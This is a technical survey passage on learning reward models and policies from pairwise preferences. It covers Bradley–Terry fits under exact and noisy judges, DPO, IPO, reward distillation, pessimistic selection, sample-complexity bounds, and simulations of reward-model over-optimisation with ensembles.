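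### One noisy label looks like an exact answer

A finite fit can also fail to exist when the judge is noisy, because a pair labeled only once still has one winner and one loser. If no two pairs share an action, training can fit every label perfectly, and each learned gap grows as it would after an exact answer. For a near-tie with a true gap of 0.01 and β = 1, the label is little better than a coin flip, but the predicted probability of the labeled winner still approaches 1.

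Pairs that share actions can reveal noise by forming a cycle, but often they don't. Suppose a judge with β = 1 labels each pair among A, B and C once. The three labels form a cycle 13 percent of the time, give the correct ranking 47 percent of the time, and give a consistent but wrong ranking 40 percent of the time. So in the other 87 percent of datasets, those without a cycle, no finite fit exists and nothing in the labels shows that the judge makes mistakes.

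With more labels per pair, noise is more likely to show up as conflicting labels. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) uses the simple sufficient condition that the compared pairs connect all the actions and that each action in a compared pair has beaten the other at least once. This can never hold with one label per pair. For ten actions and β = 1, the paper's bound implies that 60 labels per pair are enough to satisfy the condition with 95 percent probability when gaps are at most 2, and about 1,120 are enough when gaps are at most 5.

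Sharing features can also produce a finite best fit. When a reward model has ten weights and thousands of noisy labels, one usually exists because no choice of weights fits every label. But a large neural network can fit almost any set of labels if each pair is labelled only once. Its developers therefore face the same mathematical problem as with exact comparisons, even if their labellers are far from exact.

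### Which reward function training chooses

Near the end of training on exact answers, a pair with gap g contributes to the gradient with weight σ(−g), which is close to e^(−g). Pairs with large gaps hardly count any more, so training mainly widens the smallest gaps. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that for a linear model, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the shortest θ for which every winner scores at least 1 more than its loser. Vapnik's argument uses the same θ.

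The choice can settle comparisons that the data leave open. In the example with two features, an exact judge preferred (1,0) to (0,1) and (0,1) to (0,0). Those preferences left the order of (1,1) and (2,−1) undetermined. The table replaces the second comparison with two others that give the same information about θ, which is that θ₂ is positive.

| Second comparison | Direction of the fitted weights | Score of (1,1) | Score of (2,−1) |
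|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) beats (0,0) | (2,1) | 3 | 3 |
| (0,2) beats (0,0) | (3,1) | 4 | 5 |
| (0,½) beats (0,0) | (3,2) | 5 | 4 |

The version space is the same in all three rows, but the trained model gives a different action the higher score, or scores them equally, depending on the row. Because (0,2) is farther from (0,0) than (0,½) is, a smaller θ₂ is enough to reach the required margin. The fitted preference comes entirely from which actions happened to be in the dataset.

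When each action has its own score, the maximum-margin solution for A, B and C puts B's score halfway between the other two, whether B's true reward is 1, 1.9 or 0.1. If all scores start at zero, D stays at zero because no comparison changes it. The trained model then scores D the same as B only because of the starting value.

The direction converges slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/ln t, so stopping early also affects the learned direction. Suppose one pair appears nine times in a dataset, another appears once, and the two share no actions. When the single comparison has produced a gap of 2.2, the repeated pair has a gap of about 4.5. The difference stays close to ln 9, even though repeating an exact comparison adds no information. A developer who reads score gaps as preference strengths would conclude that the judge cares more about the repeated pair. For neural networks,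 the known results on margins are weaker than for linear models, and the features change during training.

### What a single score adds

A reward model is always transitive, so if it scores A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C. If the fitted gaps are 2 and 3, the gap between A and C is 5, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.993 even if the dataset never compares them. Under an exact judge, the inferred order is correct because the judge's true reward is also a single number.

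A preference model doesn't have to infer that A beats C when A beats B and B beats C. The simplest version has a separate value for each pair, so comparisons of A–B and B–C leave A–C at its starting probability of 1/2. For ten actions, such a model has 45 values to learn, while a reward model has only nine independent reward differences. A preference model can also predict that C beats A without contradicting any recorded answer. A neural preference model shares parameters between pairs and will usually make some prediction about A–C, but its form doesn't guarantee that the prediction is transitive.

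This flexibility is useful for cycles like the one in the three-voter example. With one answer per pair, a reward model fits that cycle best by giving all three actions the same score, which predicts 1/2 for every pair. This fit is finite because the cycle makes the comparison graph strongly connected. The preference model can fit all three answers, and its predictions approach certainty, as they do for exact answers. When exact labels come from one true reward, cycles don't occur. Transitivity then gives the reward model correct answers that the preference model would need more data to learn.

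### DPO when a preference is certain

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy with the same loss, so its gaps grow without limit too. Let w be the winning response and l the losing one. The implicit score gap is

g = τ · ln[ (π(w)/π_ref(w)) / (π(l)/π_ref(l)) ],

where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the reference policy. Rearranging gives

π(w)/π(l) = (π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) · e^(g/τ).

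As g goes to infinity, this ratio goes to infinity for every positive τ. Since π(w) is at most 1, π(l) must go to zero. The KL penalty has no effect on this limit.

The value of τ still matters when training stops after a finite time. Suppose a policy starts with two equally likely responses and gradient descent acts directly on the logarithm of their ratio. With τ = 1, the loser's probability falls to 1 percent at about t = 100. With τ = 10, this takes until about t = 10¹⁸, which no training run would reach. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that the penalty can slow training but can't change what it converges to.

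Training can lower the loser's probability without raising the winner's, because the loss depends only on their ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives w and l probability 0.4 each and an unseen response u the remaining 0.2. With τ = 1, a policy that gives 0.999 to w and 0.001 to l has a loss of about 0.001. A policy that gives 0.001 to w, one billionth to l and almost everything else to u has a loss of about 0.000001. The second policy fits the comparison better but almost never produces the preferred response.

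Fisch and colleagues assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each probability freely. They prove that the loss then reaches its lower limit whenever the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero and each winner keeps some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore move to responses outside the dataset. The result describes which policies have the lowest loss, but it doesn't imply that gradient descent will find the worst of them.

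A simpler model in the same paper shows how training can move in that direction. The policy picks each word independently of the other words and of its position. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and the judge prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Training raises the unnormalised log-probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", but leaves the other two unchanged because they occur equally often in both sentences. The probability of "the cat sat" starts at 1.6 percent and rises a little, then falls. When "cat" has gone up by 3 and "dog" down by 3, the preferred sentence has a probability of 0.2 percent, and "cat cat cat" has a probability of about 75 percent. Real language models take context into account, but they also share parameters between responses, so changes made for one pair can move probability to other text.

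### Giving the gap a finite target

Azar and colleagues, whose argument Fisch and colleagues discuss, attribute the problem to converting win probabilities into rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite reward gap, which outweighs any KL penalty. Azar and colleagues' alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the win probability itself. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps its effect.

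For one certain pair, suppose each response faces an opponent drawn equally often from w and l, and a response wins half the time against itself. The winner's average win probability is then 3/4 and the loser's is 1/4. The KL-regularised policy for these two values has a log ratio, relative to the reference policy, of (3/4 − 1/4)/τ = 1/(2τ). IPO trains towards this target with the loss

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

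where h is the logarithm in the DPO formula, so that g = τh. Starting from equal probabilities, the winner ends up with 62 percent at τ = 1 and 99.3 percent at τ = 0.1. The loser keeps a positive probability in both cases.

This prevents infinite gaps, but it sets the same target for a tiny preference and an enormous one. It can also make the policy depend on redundant comparisons. In the running example with τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy over A, B and C, comparing only A–B and B–C gives A a probability of 0.51. Adding the comparison A–C, whose answer already follows from the other two, lowers this to 0.45. All three pairs now have a target gap of 0.5, but these targets can't all be met because the A–C gap must equal the sum of the other two. The least-squares compromise is a gap of 1/3 for A–B and B–C and 2/3 for A–C.

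Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation instead. A developer first trains an explicit reward model, then trains the policy so that the gap between its implicit scores for two responses matches the gap between the reward model's scores. The loss on each pair is the squared difference between these gaps and no longer depends on which response won. IPO is a special case in which the winner has reward 1 and the loser 0, apart from a factor of two in the definition of τ.

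Because the explicit rewards are finite, the policy doesn't have to push any losing response's probability to zero. The rewards are finite because the reward model's training is stopped or regularised. If it trained on exact answers without limit, its reward gaps would become infinite too. Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularise. They also prove that distilling the true reward gives the optimal KL-regularised policy if the training pairs cover every possible prompt and pair of responses.

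Without that coverage, distillation doesn't control the probability of unseen responses. In the example with w, l and u, suppose the explicit gap between w and l is 2 and τ = 1. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 match this gap, but so do 0.0088, 0.0012 and 0.99. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic version adds a penalty on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the new one. This penalty becomes very large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a response the reference policy often produces. Among the policies that match the gap, the penalty is smallest for the first, which keeps the total probability of w and l at 0.8.

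Distillation, DPO and IPO were compared on summaries of online posts. A scoring model relabelled all the comparisons and later judged the trained policies, so the reward behind the labels was known. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share won by the longer summary ranged from 20 to 80 percent across sets. Distillation, especially with the pessimistic penalty, did better than DPO and IPO when the training set had a misleading length bias. Without the bias, the methods performed similarly. The experiment therefore supports distillation mainly as a way to handle a biased selection of comparisons, which can remain a problem even when every label is correct.

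### A policy that can't represent the reward

The DPO examples so far assume a policy flexible enough to fit every answer. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines policies that are too restricted to do this. DPO then fits the closest reward function the policy can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. This can lead to the wrong action even with unlimited data from a Bradley–Terry judge.

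The paper's example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ because the first response wins most of the comparisons.

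Exact labels don't prevent this. Suppose 98 comparisons are between the first and third responses, and each of the other two pairs is compared once. With τ = 10, minimising the DPO loss gives a θ of about 0.35. The probability of the best response falls from 33 to 23 percent, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.91. The fit is finite because no value of θ agrees with all three answers, but it is wrong. Optimising the true reward directly would lower θ and give a better policy.

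Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards can fall outside the set the policy can represent. These variables move the solution closer to what separate reward learning and policy optimisation would produce. In their language-model experiments, AuxDPO matches held-out preferences better than DPO. IPO and distillation are meant to prevent a different failure, in which a very flexible policy follows deterministic preferences to an extreme.

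### Choosing the highest score, and the case for pessimism

A finite fit can still lead to a bad decision if the learner simply takes the action with the highest score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this greedy rule can fail however many comparisons the dataset contains. Their example has four actions, with rewards that depend on two features. (A third weight only makes the weights add up to zero.)

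| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1,1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1,0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0,0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0,1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, provides the only information about the first feature. A judge with β = 1 gets that comparison wrong 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the fitted model gives the first feature a positive weight, and the learner picks a₁ or a₂, losing at least 1 compared with a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ can't correct this, so the average loss stays above 0.1.

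An exact judge would label both pairs correctly. The first feature would get a negative weight and the second a positive one, so the learner would correctly pick a₄. But greedy choice can fail with exact answers for another reason. Suppose the true weights are (3,2) and the dataset contains only two comparisons, in which (1,0) beats (0,1) and (0,2) beats (0,0). As shown earlier, training converges to the direction (3,1). If the action (4,−5) is also available, the model gives it a score of 7 and ranks it above (1,1), which scores 4. But its true reward is only 2, compared with 5 for (1,1) and 3 for (1,0), which won a comparison in the dataset. Repeating the two comparisons won't change the choice.

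A pessimistic learner instead rates each action by the lowest reward that is still plausible. If we fix the scale in this example by requiring θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, the exact answers leave θ₁ anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The reward of (1,1) is always 1, but that of (4,−5) could be almost as low as −0.5. The pessimistic learner therefore picks (1,1), which is in fact the best available action.

Zhu and colleagues do this for noisy data by subtracting a penalty from each fitted reward. The penalty is larger in directions where the compared actions rarely differ. In their four-action example, the penalty for the first feature doesn't shrink as n grows, because only one comparison provides information about it, while the penalty for the second shrinks like 1/√n. The learner therefore avoids a₁ and a₂ and eventually chooses a₄, although a₄ never appeared in a comparison. In a simulation with 10 to 500 comparisons,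 repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic learner's loss approached zero while the greedy learner's did not.

The guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best action, but not those of every bad one. If the best action depends on a feature that the data don't cover, a pessimistic method can reject that action. The result can also depend on a reference point that the method subtracts from all features, because comparisons measure differences between actions and provide no natural zero.

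Greedy choice is less risky when the learner keeps collecting comparisons. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that if a learner repeatedly fits a model and samples from the resulting KL-regularised policy, its total regret over T rounds grows only like ln T. This policy gives every response some probability, so later comparisons can correct an early mistake. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes one of the complexity measures from the bound for Bradley–Terry judges, but a factor of e^(2η) remains, where η is the inverse of the KL weight τ. With a weak KL penalty, the learner may almost never sample a response that it has underrated.

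### Why bounds grow with the reward range

Large reward gaps make it easy to see which of two actions is better, yet many theorems require more comparisons as the range of rewards grows. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the required number is proportional to 1/γ², where γ is a lower bound on the slope of σ. The exponent in their lemma's formula for γ is half the one in their proof. With the proof's exponent, γ is the slope at the largest possible gap R, and 1/γ² grows like e^(2R).

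*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) illustrates the size of these factors. With rewards between −5 and 5, the inverse slope at the largest gap is already above 22,000. The factor arises because the analysis converts an error in the win rate into an error in the reward gap. Gaps are hard to measure when the answers are almost certain, as the Fisher information showed.

The learner does need exponentially many comparisons when it makes the wrong ones. Suppose A and B have rewards of 10 and 9, C has a reward of 0, and β = 1. If the learner compares A and B only with C, both win almost every time, and it needs about 75,000 comparisons of each with C to tell with 95 percent confidence which wins more often. If the learner compares A directly with B, a majority vote over 11 answers is enough.

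*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases a learning method, SE-POPO, on this observation. Earlier methods often compare the current policy's responses with those of the initial policy. Once the current policy is much better, its responses win nearly every time and the comparisons no longer show how to improve it. SE-POPO periodically replaces the policy that the current one is compared with.

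1. The learner starts with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. It trains a new policy to beat this opponent as often as possible, with a bonus for responses that might have a high win rate.
3. The new policy becomes the opponent, and the learner repeats the process for about R intervals.

Each interval improves the opponent by at least a constant amount while the opponent is still far from optimal. Once the gap between the current response and the opponent's is at most 1, a lemma limits the shortfall in reward to 20R times the shortfall in win probability, with no exponential factor. For a permitted reward loss of ε, the total number of comparisons is at most on the order of dR⁷/ε², where d is the number of features in a linear model of the win probabilities. This bound leaves out logarithmic factors and a term for the number of possible reward functions.

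A polynomial bound can still be large. Ignoring the other factors, R⁷ is 10 million at R = 10, while e^R is about 22,000. R⁷ falls below e^R only when R is above about 21, and below e^(2R) only when R is above about 7. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, but an appendix extends the analysis to more general models.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the opponent matters by training an 8-billion-parameter language model. One version compared pairs of responses from the latest policy, and another compared the latest policy with the initial one. In the second version, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds of training, as their explanation predicts. In a separate test on held-out prompts, the full method reached a win rate of 73.3 percent against the initial model, compared with 72.4 percent for repeated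 DPO. This difference is small, so the experiment is better evidence for the explanation than for a large practical gain.

Some later work still has the exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger bonus to responses whose features past comparisons cover poorly. It measures regret in win probability, but the width of its confidence bound is still inversely proportional to the smallest slope of σ. For reward gaps of up to 5, this multiplies the width by about 150. The paper's practical algorithm replaces the theoretical width with an estimate based on past comparisons.

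*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) finds that these large factors often come from using one worst-case slope for all comparisons. Some analyses instead keep the slope for each pair, which gives better results when a learner mostly compares actions of similar quality, where σ is steep.

None of these bounds covers an exact judge. Increasing β changes the answers in the same way as increasing R, so e^R and R⁷ both become infinite in the noiseless limit. Yet a learner that chooses its comparisons needs only K − 1 of them to find the best of K actions, because it doesn't need to measure any gap.

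## Simulations with a known reward: noise, reward gaps and missing comparisons

In a simulation, the experimenter defines the true reward, uses it to label comparisons, and can then check the trained model against it on any pair of actions. This check is impossible with human labels because the reward behind them is unknown. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, such as the judge's consistency or the choice of pairs. Simulations show what an ordinary training run does with a limited dataset, whereas proofs often cover only the best or worst case.

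The drawback is that the experimenter's reward may be unlike anything people want. A model that recovers a reward defined by a small neural network might not recover human preferences equally well. A failure in a simulation with exact labels shows that a problem can occur without labelling errors, but not how often it occurs in practice.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs that its learned scores put in the right order. They explain this accuracy by the margin, which is the reward gap between two actions, and by connectivity, which is how well the compared pairs link the actions in the test.

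The margin matters because a learned gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. Underestimating the gap by 0.02 reverses the order if the true gap is 0.01, but not if it is 0.5.

To define connectivity, take two score functions f and g that the model could learn. Let Δf be the gap that f gives to a pair. Connectivity, written κ here, is the smallest possible value of a ratio:

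κ = min over f and g of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over test actions).

If κ is close to zero, some f and g disagree in the test but agree almost perfectly on the compared pairs, so the data can hardly distinguish them. When each of K actions has its own score, κ is K times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from how often each pair occurs. The table applies this to the running example, with all four actions equally common in the test.

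| Comparisons among A, B, C and D | κ |
|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 2.67 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D equally often | 0.78 |
| A–D once in 100 comparisons, the rest spread over A–B, B–C and A–C | 0.053 |
| A–B, B–C and A–C only | 0 |

In the last row, D's score can take any value without changing a prediction about the compared pairs.

Preference datasets for language models would also have a connectivity of zero if each response had its own score, because N responses typically appear in only N/2 comparisons, so the graph consists of separate pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models appear in more than 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model can learn from separate pairs only because it calculates scores from features that responses share. For a linear model, κ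 is low when some combination of features varies in the test but rarely differs within a compared pair.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error (MSE) of the learned gaps is at most a complexity term divided by κ. The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and smaller for larger datasets. For any threshold k, the accuracy is then at least

P(true gap is at least k) − MSE/k².

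Suppose 90 percent of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the MSE is at most 0.01. The accuracy is then at least 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. If the connectivity is a quarter as large, the bound on the MSE rises to 0.04 and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0.74. Offsetting this with more data alone would take about 16 times as many comparisons, because the complexity term typically shrinks like one over the square root of their number.

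The theorem assumes a Bradley–Terry judge and scores within a fixed range, and its constants depend on that range, so it doesn't cover the noiseless limit, where the fitted scores grow without bound.

### Evenly spaced rewards are easier to learn

To test the theory, Pukdee and colleagues created 16 items, each a list of 128 random numbers. The items serve as both prompts and responses. A two-layer neural network turns each item into eight numbers, and the reward of a response is the cosine similarity between its eight numbers and the prompt's, so rewards lie between −1 and 1. The learner trains a network of the same design, so it can represent the true reward. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

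Pukdee and colleagues draw the winner and loser of each pair independently from different distributions, rather than choosing a pair and then labelling it. The winner's distribution is the loser's with each response's probability multiplied by e^r and then rescaled. In a pair containing responses y and y′, the odds that y is the winner are therefore e^(r(y) − r(y′)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. But changing the rewards also changes which pairs appear.

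The first experiment compares the original reward with a version that keeps the ranking but spaces the 16 rewards evenly, 0.125 apart. The learner was substantially more accurate with the even spacing. The difference was largest on the pairs with the smallest original gaps and narrowed as the dataset grew.

Label noise explains most of this advantage. With a gap of 0.125, the better response wins 53 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.01, it wins 50.25 percent of the time, and the learner needs about 156 times as many answers to tell which is better. If an exact judge labelled a fixed list of pairs, the two versions of the reward would produce identical datasets, because they rank the responses identically. The experiment therefore tests learning from noisy answers, even though the simulated reward has no error.

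### What low connectivity predicts

In the second experiment, the reward stays the same but the pairs change. The probability of drawing a response as the loser is proportional to e^(αr), for values of α between −16 and 16. Under the rule for winners, the probability of drawing a response as the winner is then proportional to e^((α + 1)r).

| α | Weight of each response as loser | Weight as winner | Estimated κ |
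|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | e^(−16r) | e^(−15r) | 0.033 |
| −4 | e^(−4r) | e^(−3r) | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | e^(−r/2) | e^(r/2) | 3.97 |
| 0 | equal | e^r | 3.28 |
| 4 | e^(4r) | e^(5r) | 0.49 |
| 16 | e^(16r) | e^(17r) | 0.006 |

Almost all the comparisons are among the worst responses at α = −16, where the winners' weights, like the losers', are concentrated at the bottom of the ranking, and among the best at α = 16. Pukdee and colleagues describe the negative values of α as easy comparisons because the losers have low rewards, but this isn't quite right, because the winners can have low rewards too. Connectivity is highest at α = −0.5, where the winners' weights mirror the losers'.

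The extreme values gave both low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity usually went with high accuracy, but not always. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the worst-case definition of κ, which can be low because of functions that are nothing like the true reward. This explains how a learner could succeed despite low connectivity, but not why one would fail when connectivity is high.

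Those failures are possible because connectivity depends only on which pairs are compared, not on the answers. If the reward gaps are tiny, a noisy judge's answers are close to coin flips even when every pair is well covered. A dataset that is too small can cause the same failures.

Exact answers can also be uninformative in a well-connected dataset. Suppose every comparison is between the best of 16 items and one of the others. With a separate score for each item, κ is 1.07, half of the 2.13 for a dataset that covers all pairs equally. As in the earlier example where A and B were each compared only with C, we could eventually rank all 16 items from a noisy Bradley–Terry judge's win rates, but we could learn nothing about the order of the other 15 from an exact judge's answers.

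The estimates of κ are uncertain at extreme values of α. They come from training two networks, f and g, to make the ratio as small as possible, and they are too high if training misses the true minimum. Repeated runs gave values that varied by at most about 10 percent for α between −4 and 4, but by 96 percent at α = −16.

### When a more consistent judge makes links disappear

The third experiment multiplies all rewards by β, which has the same effect as making the judge more consistent. As β grows, the answers become nearly certain, but connectivity falls because the best response wins more often.

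With 16 rewards spaced 0.125 apart and losers drawn uniformly, the best response is the winner in 14 percent of draws at β = 1 and in 71 percent at β = 10. At β = 10, a response from the lower half of the ranking wins only about once in 22,000 draws, so the dataset contains almost no information about the order within that half.

Pukdee and colleagues compared drawing losers uniformly with drawing them from a distribution chosen to maximise κ. The second distribution raised connectivity at every β, but it improved accuracy only when β was large. When β was small, the reward gaps were too narrow relative to the noise for better connectivity to help. The main obstacle therefore changed from noise to missing comparisons as the judge became more consistent.

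This trade-off comes from drawing the winner and the loser separately. If a developer fixes the pairs before asking the judge, a larger β leaves the comparison graph unchanged and only makes the labels more reliable. The result is therefore more relevant to datasets in which a strong model writes the preferred responses and a weak model writes the rejected ones than to datasets in which one model writes both. As Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge, maximising κ in the experiment also required the true reward, which a developer doesn't know.

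In a final test, Pukdee and colleagues used preferences that no single reward can represent. They added cycles to the win probabilities without changing the best-fitting scores. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores moved towards the same target with and without the cycles. The predicted win probabilities ended up 2.8 percentage points from the truth on average without cycles and 6.6 points with them, and more data would not remove all of the error in the second case.

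### Warm-starting a bandit with 20 comparisons

Agnihotri and colleagues draw the pairs before the judge labels them, so in their simulations a more consistent judge never leaves the learner with fewer comparisons. They test the practical version of warmPref-PS, which learns from offline comparisons before trying actions. In every round, the learner drops each offline comparison with probability 1/2, adds random noise to the rewards it has observed, perturbs its prior and then finds the best-fitting weights. These random changes make the fitted weights behave roughly like the posterior sample that the original method would draw.

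By default, there are ten actions with four features, 20 uniformly drawn comparisons and 100 rounds. The judge has β = 10 and λ = 100, where λ measures how well the judge knows the true reward. The results are averages over five runs.

Regret fell as β or λ increased. It also fell as the dataset grew, even with a mediocre judge (β = 5). With this judge, just five comparisons reduced regret by 25 to 50 percent. These results show a benefit that the paper's regret bound is too loose to establish.

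An additional test varied the number of features and how similar the actions were to one another.

| Setting | Regret without the comparisons | Regret with warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features, correlation 0.1 | 58.2 ± 0.5 | 32.7 ± 1.8 |
| 2 features, correlation 0.8 | 61.4 ± 1.2 | 34.0 ± 3.1 |
| 5 features, correlation 0.1 | 60.4 ± 0.8 | 34.1 ± 3.1 |
| 5 features, correlation 0.8 | 64.2 ± 1.6 | 34.8 ± 2.9 |

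The comparisons reduce regret by about 45 percent in every row, far more than the spread between runs. Five runs are too few to rank the settings within the last column, where the bottom three rows differ by less than one point. They also sample very few of the possible reward functions, although the performance measure is meant to average over all of them.

The test closest to the noiseless limit uses a deterministic judge, which always chooses the action with the higher estimated reward. The judge's estimate of each weight has a random error, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 at λ = 100. The learner wrongly assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but it still had less regret than the methods it was compared with.

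This shows that a learner can benefit from nearly exact answers even when it treats them as noisy. It doesn't show how much better the learner would do without that mistake. If β = 10 and the gap is 0.1, the learner treats the answer as 73 percent reliable when it is almost certain to be correct. A learner that treated the answers as nearly exact could discard every action that clearly lost, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test one.

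They also tested learners that had the wrong β or λ, or had to estimate β. These learners performed worse, but still better than without the offline data. One of the two estimates of β uses the entropy of the actions in the dataset, meaning how evenly the actions occur. When the pairs come from a fixed uniform distribution, this entropy contains no information about β, because the judge doesn't affect which actions appear. The other estimate, maximum likelihood, is infinite for an exact judge with a linear reward, because some set of weights fits every answer and a larger β makes those answers more probable.

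### Language models with a stand-in for the true reward

In simulations with language models, researchers usually use a large reward model in place of the true reward. This "gold" model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller reward model learns from the labels. They then search for responses that the smaller model scores highly and score them with the gold model. Over-optimisation occurs when the smaller model's score keeps rising during this search while the gold score starts to fall.

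One way to search is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. Its divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,024 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. The other common method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps to raise the learned score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up in a 2023 paper on scaling laws, using noise-free labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with exact labels and with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used prompted language models as judges instead of a gold reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton varied β in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the published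 version of their work on Bradley–Terry models.

| Study | Source of the labels | Label errors | Comparisons | Over-optimisation with a single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold model, 6.9 billion parameters | None | Several dataset sizes | Yes |
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 simulated annotators | 25% flipped, plus disagreement | 10,000 | Yes |
| Dubois and colleagues | One GPT-4 prompt | No flips added | 10,000 | None seen |
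| Coste and colleagues | Gold model, 7 billion parameters | None, or 25% flipped | 46,000 | Yes, in both cases |
| Sun and colleagues | Gold models with Bradley–Terry noise | 5% to 38% | 5,000 to 40,000 | Study compares final rewards |

### Over-optimisation with exact labels

Over-optimisation can occur without label noise. According to Coste and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found it at every size of reward model and dataset they tried, although larger models and more data reduced it. Coste and colleagues reproduced this pattern with openly available models.

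Searching over many responses makes rare mistakes more common. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates a quirk that occurs in one response out of 100,000. A dataset of 46,000 pairs has a 40 percent chance of containing no examples of the quirk, and then even perfect labels can't correct the mistake. A policy that generates one response per prompt will almost never show the quirk, but best-of-12,500 sampling will generate it on about 12 percent of prompts and select it each time.

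Coste and colleagues' experiment also shows how much exact labels leave undetermined. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. With exact labels, the five models' scores initially differed little. When PPO optimised their average, the variance between their scores almost tripled as the models disagreed more about the responses PPO found.

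This disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the five scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The two-feature example from the geometric proofs shows why the choice matters. In that example, weights in the directions (3,1), (2,1) and (3,2) all fit the two exact answers. Each set of weights in the table is scaled to add up to 1.

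| Action | Score under (3,1) | Under (2,1) | Under (3,2) | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4,−5) | 1.75 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.90 |

The mean favours (4,−5), while the other two rules favour (1,1). If the true weights are (3,2), as in the earlier example, (1,1) is the better action.

With best-of-n sampling and exact labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) gave final gold scores up to about 30 percent higher than single reward models did. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the scores were up to about 75 percent higher. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but the mean did so only with exact labels.

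With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01). With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of τ = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and this larger penalty lowered the final gold score considerably.

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble prevents overrating only if at least one model scores the response accurately. The five models share their pretraining and their data, so they may all overrate the same responses.

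AlpacaFarm seems to contradict the claim that over-optimisation persists without noise. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on the preferences of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped, performance rose and then fell, as it did with human labels. When they used a single GPT-4 prompt for both training and evaluation, they saw no decline. They suggest that inconsistent labels cause part of the over-optimisation by making the reward model worse.

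GPT-4 was not an exact judge, however. Dubois and colleagues measured how often, on average, a further label contradicts the majority of three others. The rate was 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy simulated annotators. The search may also have stopped too early to reach the decline, since AlpacaFarm's best-of-n sampling used up to 1,024 responses, compared with 12,500 in Coste and colleagues' experiment. AlpacaFarm's reward model also started from a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. The largest reward model in Coste and colleagues' study had 1.3 billion, and most of their experiments used one with 44 million. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

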